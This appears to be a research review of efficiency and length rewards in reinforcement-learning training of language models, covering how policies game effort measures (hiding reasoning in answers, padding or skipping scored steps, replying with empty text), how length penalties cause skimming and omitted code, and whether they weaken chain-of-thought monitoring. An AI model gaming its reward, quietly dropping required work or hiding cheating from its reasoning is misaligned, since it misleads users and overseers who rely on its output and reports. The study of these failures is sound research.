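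The paper traces this to the single advantage that all the tokens in an attempt share, which counts against even a working call if the final answer is wrong. Wrong attempts also tend to contain more tool use, because a model whose code fails usually tries again. Suppose three correct attempts each take two turns, with 30 tool-call tokens per turn, and one wrong attempt takes four turns, with 60 per turn. This system normalises over turns, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.82 and the wrong one −1.22. The tool-call tokens then receive

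180 × 0.82 − 240 × 1.22 ≈ −147

in total, although three of the four attempts succeeded.

This system averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch rather than within each answer, so long attempts count for more. Compared with weighting every attempt equally, this turned the total for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Averaging within each answer would have the opposite bias, which Liu, Chen and colleagues criticise.

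However, a negative total doesn't prove that training discourages tools. Adding a constant to every advantage would change the total without changing the expected update, which is also why GRPO can subtract a group's mean. Better evidence comes from the proposed fix, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA). It raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average is at least zero, compares attempts with and without tools on the same question, and keeps retraining the model on calls from earlier correct attempts. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-weight model and from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-weight model. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about three points.

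With an older method called ReTool, the smaller model increasingly answered without tools, and its accuracy in training still improved. A designer who had added a penalty per tool call to that run would probably have blamed the penalty for the drop in tool use. Any test of such a penalty therefore needs an otherwise identical run without it.

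## How do policies cheat the measure of effort itself?

An efficiency bonus depends on the rules for counting effort, such as where one step ends or which tokens belong to the reasoning stage. A policy can score well under those rules without doing less work, or by skipping work that the designer wanted.

### Reasoning moved into the answer

The clearest case is a model that earns extra reward for skipping its reasoning stage and then reasons in the answer. Gan and colleagues found this with AutoThink, a three-stage training method from 2025. When they tested a model from the first stage on AIME24, its "non-thinking" answers averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses.

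AutoThink's basic reward for a right or wrong answer is 2 or −1 without the reasoning stage and 1 or 0 with it. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with long reasoning and 10% of the time without:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reasons in the reasoning stage | 0.60 |
| Answers without reasoning | −0.70 |
| Skips the stage and reasons in the answer | 0.80 |

If the chance of success is above 50% and doesn't depend on where the model puts its reasoning, the model earns more reward by moving the reasoning into the answer.

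The AIME24 figure is extreme. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the same model's non-thinking answers averaged 5,876 tokens and its thinking responses 9,712. After AutoThink's third stage, which also compresses the reasoning, those averages fell to 2,570 and 7,413.

Gan and colleagues also trained a model with AutoThink's basic reward and measured the share of its non-thinking answers that contained words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suggest that the model was still exploring. The share rose from 3.9% after 100 updates to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500, so a designer who checked only early in training would have missed the problem.

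The obvious remedy is to limit the length of non-thinking answers. A method called AdaptThink applies the same limit to every question, but one limit may not suit both easy and hard questions. Suppose a plain solution takes 100 tokens for an easy question and 1,500 for a hard one, and hidden reasoning lengthens the easy answer to 900. A limit of 500 would block the hidden reasoning but also reject the plain solution to the hard question. Raising the limit to 2,000 would accept that solution but also let the model hide all its reasoning on the easy question.

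Gan and colleagues' method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), sets a separate length limit for non-thinking answers to each question. A thinking response ends with a written solution, which normally contains no further exploration. TNT doubles the average length of these solutions across the group of rollouts to get the limit, so solutions averaging 600 tokens give a limit of 1,200. If no rollout in the group used the reasoning stage, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A non-thinking answer over the limit earns −2, the lowest available reward, whether it is right or wrong.

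With TNT, a 1.5-billion-weight model's average response length over the five benchmarks fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, and its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Two other models wrote 41% and 52% less, with slightly higher accuracy. On every benchmark, fewer than 10% of the 1.5-billion-weight model's non-thinking answers contained words that signal reasoning, such as "Wait". These answers averaged only 837 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning even if the model had learned to explore without such words.

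Skipped reasoning accounts for only a small part of the saving, since the model skipped it in less than 2% of its responses to AIME problems and in at most 29% on any benchmark. Most of the saving came from thinking responses, which shrank to an average of 6,736 tokens although the reward did not penalise their length. One likely cause is the training limit of about 16,000 tokens. Before training, responses to AIME24 averaged 16,865 tokens, so many would have hit the limit before reaching an answer. A run with the same limit and a reward for correctness alone would show how much TNT's bonus adds.

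The need for separate limits is also less certain than the argument suggests. In two of Gan and colleagues' printed examples, the original model's written solutions took 479 and 671 tokens, and its reasoning took 1,342 and 11,156. A single limit of 1,000 tokens would have worked for both problems. AdaptThink's non-thinking answers were longer than TNT's, averaging 2,281 to 4,103 tokens depending on the setting, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

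Models can also put text in the wrong place when the designer wants more reasoning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained models on open-ended requests, using a learned judge to score the responses. Such judges tend to favour length, and the models wrote longer answers instead of reasoning more. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty that starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048. A model could avoid this penalty by padding its reasoning to match, but a second penalty, on answers over 1,024 tokens, limits what it would gain.

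### Repeating, splitting and merging steps

Some rewards score every reasoning step separately, using a process reward model, which is a network trained to judge whether a step is correct. The designer chooses how to combine the scores, but the policy chooses how many steps to write. Suppose a solution has three steps and the second is doubtful:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
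| Original | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| First step split in two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| First step repeated three more times | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| All steps merged into one | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| First step only, then nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Padding raises the sum without limit and pulls the mean up towards 0.9, but it can't raise the minimum. A policy can do that by skipping the doubtful step or merging it into a larger one that scores better.

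Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with a reward for correctness plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One rollout earned 146.42 in total, although no step can earn more than 1. After one pass through the training data, the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 24.90% to 11.16%. Rewarding only correct answers instead raised it to 30.58%.

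Gao and colleagues also scored artificial solutions that repeated their last sentence many times. With enough repeats, these scored higher than the original solution even when the reward used the mean or subtracted a fixed penalty per step. A penalty of 0.5, for example, still leaves a gain of 0.4 for every repeat of a step that scores 0.9.

They propose two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so bad steps lose reward and good ones earn nothing. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own and leaves out the final step. The scores in between cancel, as in reward shaping, so the total is the first step's score, which in the example is 0.9 with or without the repeats. With both repairs, the step scores were safe to use but added little. Accuracy was 31.44%, less than a point above training on correct answers alone.

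*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum with the minimum. Under the sum, a 7-billion-weight model learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might lose points. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% to about 30% within 80 updates. Under the minimum, accuracy reached 49.3% without using correct answers in training, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether its answers were correct.

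Those scores come from the best version of each model saved during training, before the minimum failed. After about 270 updates, the model began replying to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, which is the exploit in the table's last row. The process reward model judges a step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that nothing will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploit in every run that relied on step scores alone. Supplying correct answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

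Merging appeared for a different reason. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts from every step's score in a rollout, so the total subtracted grew with the number of steps. Suppose that average is 0.3 and two rollouts each have step scores that add up to 1. A rollout with one step keeps 0.7, while one with five steps ends at −0.5. Subtracting the same constant from every rollout's reward would have been harmless. With this variant, the model learned to put its whole response into a single step with a huge number of tokens, which made it look very efficient by step count.

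### Learning to avoid tools

A penalty for each tool call can teach a policy to avoid tools altogether. The count is still accurate, so this is closer to misspecification than to gaming. But a low count no longer means the policy has learned which calls are worth making.

OTC, a 2025 method, rewards correct answers more if they use fewer tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes it as removing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. However, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training, before a policy has learned when tools help, can discourage it from exploring them.

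Their own figures make this plausible. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.6% on five mathematics benchmarks without tools and 45.5% when prompted to use them. After GRPO training with tools, it reached 60.2%. Tool calls lowered accuracy at the start, so a penalty would have given the policy one more reason to drop them. (Tool use can also deteriorate without a penalty, as in the TACA experiments.)

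There is less direct evidence about OTC. Chen and colleagues did not test it. *AdaTIR* (2026) did, and reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, with a drop of 14.2% in one case. But the paper promotes a competing method, and it allowed only one tool call per problem, so the penalty could affect only whether the model used the tool at all.

EAPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, forbids tools in at least two of the 16 rollouts on each question, which shows whether the model can manage without them. A correct answer to a mathematics problem then earns

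d + (1 − d)·e^(−(c − m))

where d is the share of rollouts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in this rollout and m is the fewest in any correct one. Suppose one correct rollout used no tools and another used two calls. If 12 of the 16 rollouts succeeded, the one with two calls earns 0.35. If only two succeeded, it earns 0.89. And if no correct rollout used fewer than two calls, it earns the full 1.

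Compared with GRPO, EAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over nine benchmarks from about 54 to 58 and cut its tool calls from 1.8 to 1.5 per question. The whole reduction came from four sets of fact-lookup questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. Calls on mathematics questions stayed at about one. EAPO also changes how heavily training weights individual tokens, which could explain part of the higher accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues removed only the tool penalty, the model made 3.49 calls per question instead of 1.99 on HotpotQA, one of the four sets, and its answers were slightly worse.

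Some designers pay for more tool calls instead. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a search agent for conditions in which a sensible search can fail because of its wording, so that giving up early is the greater danger. If the answer itself earns A, the agent receives an additional

min(0.005 × calls, 0.15) × A

A fully correct answer earns 0.9, and 30 tool calls raise that to 1.035. Further calls add nothing, and an answer that earns no credit gets no bonus.

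This still rewards padding when the answer is right. An agent that finds the answer in five calls can gain about 0.11 by making 25 pointless ones. If all 16 rollouts on a question are fully correct, their rewards may differ only because of the number of calls, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies that difference. A separate penalty of 0.05 for each repetition removes the gain from copying the same text, but it may not catch pointless searches with new wording.

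The trained agent was 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points more accurate than the original model on three benchmarks, and it wrote 38% fewer tokens. It averaged 54.9 tool calls, well past the point where the bonus stops growing. Another version, trained with the same bonus, kept all its old search results in view instead of only the five most recent, and it averaged 29.5 calls. The bonus alone therefore doesn't determine the number of calls, and Nong and colleagues report no version trained without it.

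### Paying only for good answers

LexiHorizon's bonus and EAPO's penalty both scale with the reward for the answer, so neither encourages a quick wrong answer. *AdaptR1* adds a quality gate, which gives the bonus for skipping written reasoning only to answers with an F1 of at least 0.6. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The bonus is worth up to 20% of F1.

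In the paper's main setting, this cut reasoning tokens by 70% on average over six sets of questions, while average F1 rose from 59.3% to 60.7%. AutoThink's model moved its reasoning into its answers, but this one probably didn't, because extra words lower F1. It could have moved some into its search queries, which the reported figures wouldn't show because they cover only tokens in the reasoning stages. On three of the six sets, the model skipped reasoning every time without a loss in F1. It wasn't adapting to each question there, although those questions may not have needed written reasoning.

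Even with a gate, a policy can earn more while being wrong more often. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and a right one earns 1.2 without reasoning and 1 with it. Skipping the reasoning then earns more as long as the policy keeps at least 83% of its accuracy, so a fall from 60% to just over 50% would still raise its reward. On MuSiQue, one of the harder sets, F1 rose above 0.6 during training, then fell to about 0.45 after update 90 as the model cut more of its reasoning. A loss that large outweighs the bonus, so the training algorithm probably contributed.

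The size and form of the bonus matter too. Average F1 was 56.2% when *AdaptR1* removed the ceiling on the bonus, and 58.3% when it based the bonus on the share of rounds without reasoning, which a model can raise by taking fewer rounds.

A gate also fails when its quality check accepts wrong answers. If the correct answer is "University of California Los Angeles" and the model writes "University of California Davis", F1 is 0.67 and the wrong answer earns the bonus. Raising the gate to 1.0 would exclude it, but average F1 in the paper was slightly lower at that setting, at 59.3%. LexiHorizon uses a language model as its judge, and any answer the judge rates as at least minimally correct earns some bonus. LexiHorizon instructs the judge to ignore commands hidden in the answer.

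Checking final answers against a reference can still let useless text through. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers used a repetition detector to withhold reward from these responses, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

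## Does pressure to be brief make models careless or harder to monitor?

A model that learns to be brief on one kind of task can become brief on others too, including tasks where it needed the extra work. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two models on about 3,200 mathematics problems. A wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned

1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))

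where α sets the strength of the penalty and z, as in DDCA, is the number of standard deviations by which the answer exceeds the average correct one in length. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89.

A later version of the paper adds two tests outside mathematics. CommonSenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and Logical Deduction consists of puzzles about putting things in order. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets, for models trained with and without the penalty:

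| Model and test | No penalty | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, MATH500 | 92.7 (3,416) | 84.4 (1,678) |
| 7 billion weights, Logical Deduction | 82.2 (3,411) | 77.7 (1,627) |
| 7 billion weights, CommonSenseQA | 66.2 (623) | 65.3 (415) |
| 1.5 billion weights, Logical Deduction | 39.0 (6,212) | 24.1 (1,326) |
| 1.5 billion weights, CommonSenseQA | 46.7 (671) | 44.5 (273) |

The larger model's answers to the logic puzzles shrank by about half, the same as on MATH500, even though it wasn't trained on such puzzles. It lost 4.5 points on the puzzles and less than one on CommonSenseQA, where long reasoning had probably contributed little. The smaller model lost 15 points on the puzzles, but that figure is rough because its results without the penalty varied a lot between training runs.

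Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how a model saves tokens. In 2026, two researchers posted a study of this on the forum LessWrong. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which have four and eight billion weights, on 2,400 of the same mathematics problems. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalized only correct answers for length.

In the most extreme case, Qwen3-4B's output fell to about 15% of its original length. The researchers saw no collapse in training, possibly because they did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. When Arora and Zanette added that division to their own method, accuracy dropped sharply. The LessWrong study measured accuracy only crudely, with one attempt at each AIME 2025 problem per saved version of the model, but that was enough to detect a large loss.

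### Skimming and leaving things out

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens containing one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the mistakes. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong attempts, it considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded there were no mistakes.

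Each percentage comes from 100 attempts, so errors rose from 6 to 16. About 8 of the 16 involved skimming. The other 8 or so are close to the original 6, so skimming can account for nearly all of the increase. An increase this large would arise by chance only a few per cent of the time. But the study compares the penalised model with the original one, not with a model given the same training without a penalty, so some of the change could come from the 100 steps of training on mathematics.

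The model began skimming at the start of its reasoning, before it had written much that it could cut, so the penalty had affected its method as well as its wording. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word, so it could still do the task carefully.

This reward would not have favoured skimming if training had included the spelling task. Suppose careful answers are one standard deviation longer than the average and skimmed ones are one standard deviation shorter. A careful answer that is right 94% of the time earns 0.94 × 0.71 ≈ 0.67 on average. Skimming would have to find the mistake about 75% of the time to earn as much. The model probably learned to take shortcuts on mathematics problems, where they were safe, and then took one on a task where they weren't. Adding tasks that require careful proofreading to the training set might help more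 than changing the formula.

The other detailed test used programming tasks. The model received the code of a class, which is a group of related functions called methods, and had to move one method out of the class, update any code that called that method, and return the complete program. The researchers compared the original model, a version trained without a penalty, and their most compressed version, which was trained for 100 steps with α = 0.4 and then 60 with α = 0.6. Each version attempted each task 50 times.

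On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It usually wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then often stopped, leaving out all the later methods, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance recovered completely.

They call this a nuanced form of laziness, because the model made every change that required thought and skipped only the copying. That is fair if a programmer pastes the new code in by hand. But the instructions asked for the complete program, and a tool that replaced the old file with the model's answer would delete the working methods the model left out.

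Applying the penalty to all the tokens in the response, including the answer, probably contributed. In the mathematics training, only the final result had to be right, so the model could drop any other text from its answer without losing reward. In the programming task, most of the answer is necessary code. Counting only the reasoning tokens would remove the direct pressure to omit code, although a model could then move its reasoning into the answer, as AutoThink's model did.

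Two broader tests found less evidence of harm. In one, a judge model compared answers to 100 real chatbot requests from versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. Both versions had similar rates of invented facts, confusion, rudeness, and too much or too little information. However, a sample of 100 would reveal only large differences, and the judge may not detect a skipped check if the answer looks plausible.

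The researchers also sent 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception to three models. With the penalty, all three refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often. Their compliance rates changed only slightly, and not in a consistent direction. However, a user with a legitimate question would get less help from a curt refusal.

### Do shorter explanations hide more?

Developers can look for cheating or other bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning or having another model read it. This works only if the reasoning includes whatever led to the answer. A length penalty could encourage a model to leave that out, and *monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists such penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor.

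Both studies tested this with planted hints, a method that Anthropic introduced. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If it switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The test then measures how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

Arora and Zanette found that models trained with a length penalty acknowledged the hint less often, but the LessWrong study, which used 5,000 questions and several kinds of hint, found that they acknowledged it more often. The increase appeared in Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B and the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. It grew with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps, and was roughly proportional to how much the model's reasoning on MATH500 had shrunk.

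The two studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The LessWrong researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model mentions the professor's opinion, writes that it will think for itself, and then chooses the professor's answer anyway. That response counts as an acknowledgement in the first study but not in the second.

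The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions both before and after training. Mentions of the hint fall from 60 to 50, while cases where the model openly relies on it rise from 20 to 30. From the same responses, the first study would report a fall of ten points and the second a rise of ten.

The LessWrong researchers also repeated the original "mentions" measurement on Arora and Zanette's models and got results within the 95% confidence interval for all but one of the saved versions. This supports the original finding, but only as a finding about mentions. They got this match only after trying the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, which makes it weaker evidence than a match from a single attempt. The hint's position made a large difference to the rates, so the absolute rates from this kind of test depend heavily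 on details of the prompt.

The better measure depends on how someone uses the reasoning. If a person wants to know why the model gave an answer, it matters more whether the model admits relying on the hint, because a claim to have ignored it is misleading. But an automatic monitor that passes suspicious responses to a person can work with a bare mention, so the drop in mentions still makes monitoring harder.

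The two rates may also not be comparable, because each covers only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, and training can change which questions those are. A model that reasons less might switch more often on questions it can't answer on its own, where it openly defers to the professor. The rate of open reliance would then rise even if the model had become no more likely to disclose its reliance on any given question. Comparing only the questions on which both versions switched would reduce this problem.

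### Is it only that short answers are more open?

If a model's shorter responses already tended to be more open about the hint, the penalty could have raised the average just by making short responses more common.

To test this, the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's responses by length and measured how often the original model relied openly on the hint in each group. They then calculated what its overall rate would have been with the trained model's mix of lengths. For the version with the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase unexplained. At the same length, the penalised model was still more open than the original.

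The researchers did not find out why openness about hints increased. The reward can't have encouraged it directly, because the training problems contained no hints. One possible explanation was backtracking, which they measured by how often the model wrote "wait". Among responses of similar length, those with more backtracking were more open about the hint. The researchers suspected that a model going back and forth between two answers sometimes cites the hint to choose one. But the penalty reduced backtracking overall, so backtracking doesn't easily explain the increase.

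The pattern of openness by length also suggests that the increase may not continue. In every version of the model, openness was highest within the same range of lengths and lower for shorter or longer responses. A stronger penalty could push most responses below that range and make the model less open again. The researchers could not check this because they could not shorten the output enough without damaging the model's abilities.

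In a second test, the researchers showed the model its earlier reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant factor in its answer. They also asked whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a habit of answering "yes" would not affect the score. When its reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to report using it. This was also true when it was given reasoning written by the original model, so differences in the text can't fully explain the result. But in that case the model was reporting a choice it had not made, so the result may reflect a greater tendency to say that hints matter, not more accurate reporting of what influenced its own answers.

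A model that is open about a hint may not be open about other things. In the programming test, a judge model that read the reasoning could not tell whether the final answer would leave out methods. The reasoning didn't mention any decision to stop copying. A monitor could easily have found the omission by comparing the methods in the old and new programs, so checking a model's output can catch carelessness that its reasoning doesn't reveal.

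Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a clearer loss of openness in a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. According to the extract in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This pressure was not a length penalty, so the result shows the danger of training on the content of reasoning rather than its length.

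The evidence that length penalties make models more open comes from models with at most eight billion weights and from one family of hint tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests that larger models may rely less on written reasoning, in which case a penalty could remove more of it before accuracy suffers. The hints were harmless, and no model had been trained to hide its use of them. A model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks might benefit more from leaving things out.

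Testing larger models would be more informative if researchers could identify which part of training caused a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Using this method on a run with a length penalty might show whether the penalty or the rest of training makes a model skim or admit to using hints.

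## What does the theory of proxy objectives say about effort?

The coding model that stopped copying methods saved tokens by cutting something its training reward had never measured. Economists have long studied the same problem in workplaces. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

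### When brevity is easier to measure than quality

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among tasks, bears the cost of that effort, and is paid in proportion to measured results. If more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly, higher pay for the first draws effort away from the second.

Suppose the tasks are saving steps and improving quality. A unit of effort is worth 0.6 to the designer if it goes into brevity and 1 if it goes into quality. Efforts b on brevity and q on quality cost the agent ½b² + ½q² + ½bq, where the last term makes the two compete. The step count is exact but the quality score is noisy. Let N be the variance of that noise multiplied by the agent's aversion to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition for the best contract then gives

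pay for quality = 1/(1 + N)

pay for brevity = 0.6 − 0.5·N/(1 + N)

| Case | Pay for quality | Pay for brevity | Effort on quality | Effort on brevity | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| N = 1, smaller bonus | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| N = 1, same bonus as before | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The agent dislikes rewards that depend on luck, so noise makes it worthwhile to reward quality less. If the brevity bonus stays at 0.60 when the reward for quality falls, the agent puts more effort into saving steps than into quality. Cutting the bonus to 0.35 prevents this.

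A weaker bonus is better only while quality is worth paying for. In this example, once N exceeds about 1.9, the best contract pays nothing for quality and the full 0.60 for brevity. That makes sense if a quick, poor result still has some value. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider work that is worthless without the unmeasured part, such as a builder's attention to detail. They prove that the best contract for such work pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, provided the builder will do some work without one. A fast program that gives wrong answers is closer to this second case.

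The model doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because training a policy to maximise its average reward doesn't penalise risk. Noise that averages out to zero therefore doesn't change which policy is best. But errors in a pass/fail verdict don't average out. They shrink the reward for correcting an answer, so the step penalty should be smaller when the judge is less reliable. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so correcting an answer gains 0.6 instead of 1. Suppose also that a step is worth taking if it has more than a 5% chance of correcting the answer. With a perfect judge, the right penalty would be 0.05 per step. With this judge, a step with a 7% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.042, so a policy trained with that penalty would skip it. Lowering the penalty to 0.03 makes the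 step worth taking again.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The threshold rule of Hammar and colleagues does something similar for coding models, because a separate procedure determines when to stop and the model that writes the program gets no reward for brevity.

### What the reward leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They give each aspect of quality a distortion index,

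D = λ·r/w + (1 − λ)

where r is the aspect's weight in the reward, w is its weight in what the designer wants, and λ is how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the system's behaviour. With λ = 0.8, brevity that earns twice what it is worth has an index of 1.8. Readable code that earns nothing has an index of 0.2. If effort is equally productive everywhere, the system puts too much into the first and too little into the second.

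In Wang and Huang's model, such distortion comes from omitting or misweighting an aspect of the designer's objective, rather than from having too few scores. The objective is itself a single number, a weighted sum of every aspect, and training on that sum would cause no distortion. Their conclusions that distortion is inevitable because every evaluation is finite, and that a single overall score is the worst case, therefore don't follow from the model. They do acknowledge that effort spent on measured aspects can benefit unmeasured ones. For example, a review that finds a bug may also make the code clearer, so a penalty that removes the review loses both benefits.

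*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm can result when an objective omits something people value. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

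One example used in the theory is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which add up to a total value of 16. Shifting resources to the two rewarded attributes can raise the total to 20, when all four equal 5. If the shift continues until the other two reach zero, the rewarded attributes rise to 7.07 each, but the total falls to 14.1.

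Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if returns diminish and an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This stronger result doesn't apply to an efficiency bonus on a scored task, because a policy can't save more steps than it takes and accuracy can't fall below zero, but the consequences of a missed bug outside training have no such limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the attributes the objective leaves out fixed, or revising the objective as conditions change. ACOER is a simple version of the second remedy. It lowers its brevity weight when accuracy drops, but it reacts only to accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee is for a person who can see everything that matters and intervenes before the machine has changed much.

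### Can a step penalty be impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning two of them is not hackable, because no plan that earns more reward cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards it for only one is hackable, because the robot then earns more by cleaning that room than by cleaning the other two.

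Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. An efficiency bonus almost never meets this standard. Suppose the true reward is quality minus 0.05 per step, and the proxy subtracts 0.06 per step instead. One policy reaches a quality of 0.800 in two steps and another reaches 0.855 in three. The second is better under the true reward, by 0.705 to 0.700, but the proxy prefers the first, by 0.680 to 0.675. The proxy is therefore hackable, although choosing the wrong policy loses only 0.005 of true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

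Guarantees are easier to get when the policy has to come from a short list. In the three-task example, five policies take the same number of steps on every task, from zero to four. Any per-step penalty between about 0.0461 and 0.0576 ranks these five in the same order as the true penalty of 0.05, except that the two-step and three-step policies tie at the upper end. Even there, no pair of policies is ranked in reverse.

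Skalse and colleagues claim that a proxy of this kind, which differs from the true reward without being hackable, exists for every finite list of policies that don't all behave identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies must also not all lie on one line, a condition Skalse and colleagues missed. For example, suppose the policies differ only in how often they choose three reviews instead of one. Any two rewards that distinguish these policies rank them in either the same order or the reverse order, so no proxy of this kind exists.

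The impossibility result applies to language models because they sample tokens from adjustable probabilities. A designer who wants a guarantee could train the model without rewarding brevity, then choose a stopping rule from a short list.

### Why improvement turns into decline

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between two directions, after removing what no policy can affect, measures how much the rewards disagree, and two rewards at an angle of zero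 rank all policies identically.

To illustrate the mechanism in two dimensions, let s be the share of steps saved and q the quality, with s between 0 and 1 and 0.8s + q at most 1. The designer values 0.3s + q but the reward is s + q, so the angle between the two objectives is about 28°.

| Stage of training | Steps saved | Quality | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
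| Reaches the boundary | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| End | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

At first, the policy can save steps and improve quality at the same time. Once it reaches the boundary, it can raise its reward only by giving up 0.8 units of quality for each unit of steps saved. The reward then keeps rising slowly while the true value falls.

The slower rise gives a warning. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can safely stop as soon as

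gain in reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the reward's direction

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.47 × 1.41 ≈ 0.67. The reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance before the boundary and by 0.16 after it, so training stops at the boundary, where the true value is highest.

They tested the theory on small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often a designer's length penalty would cause a decline.

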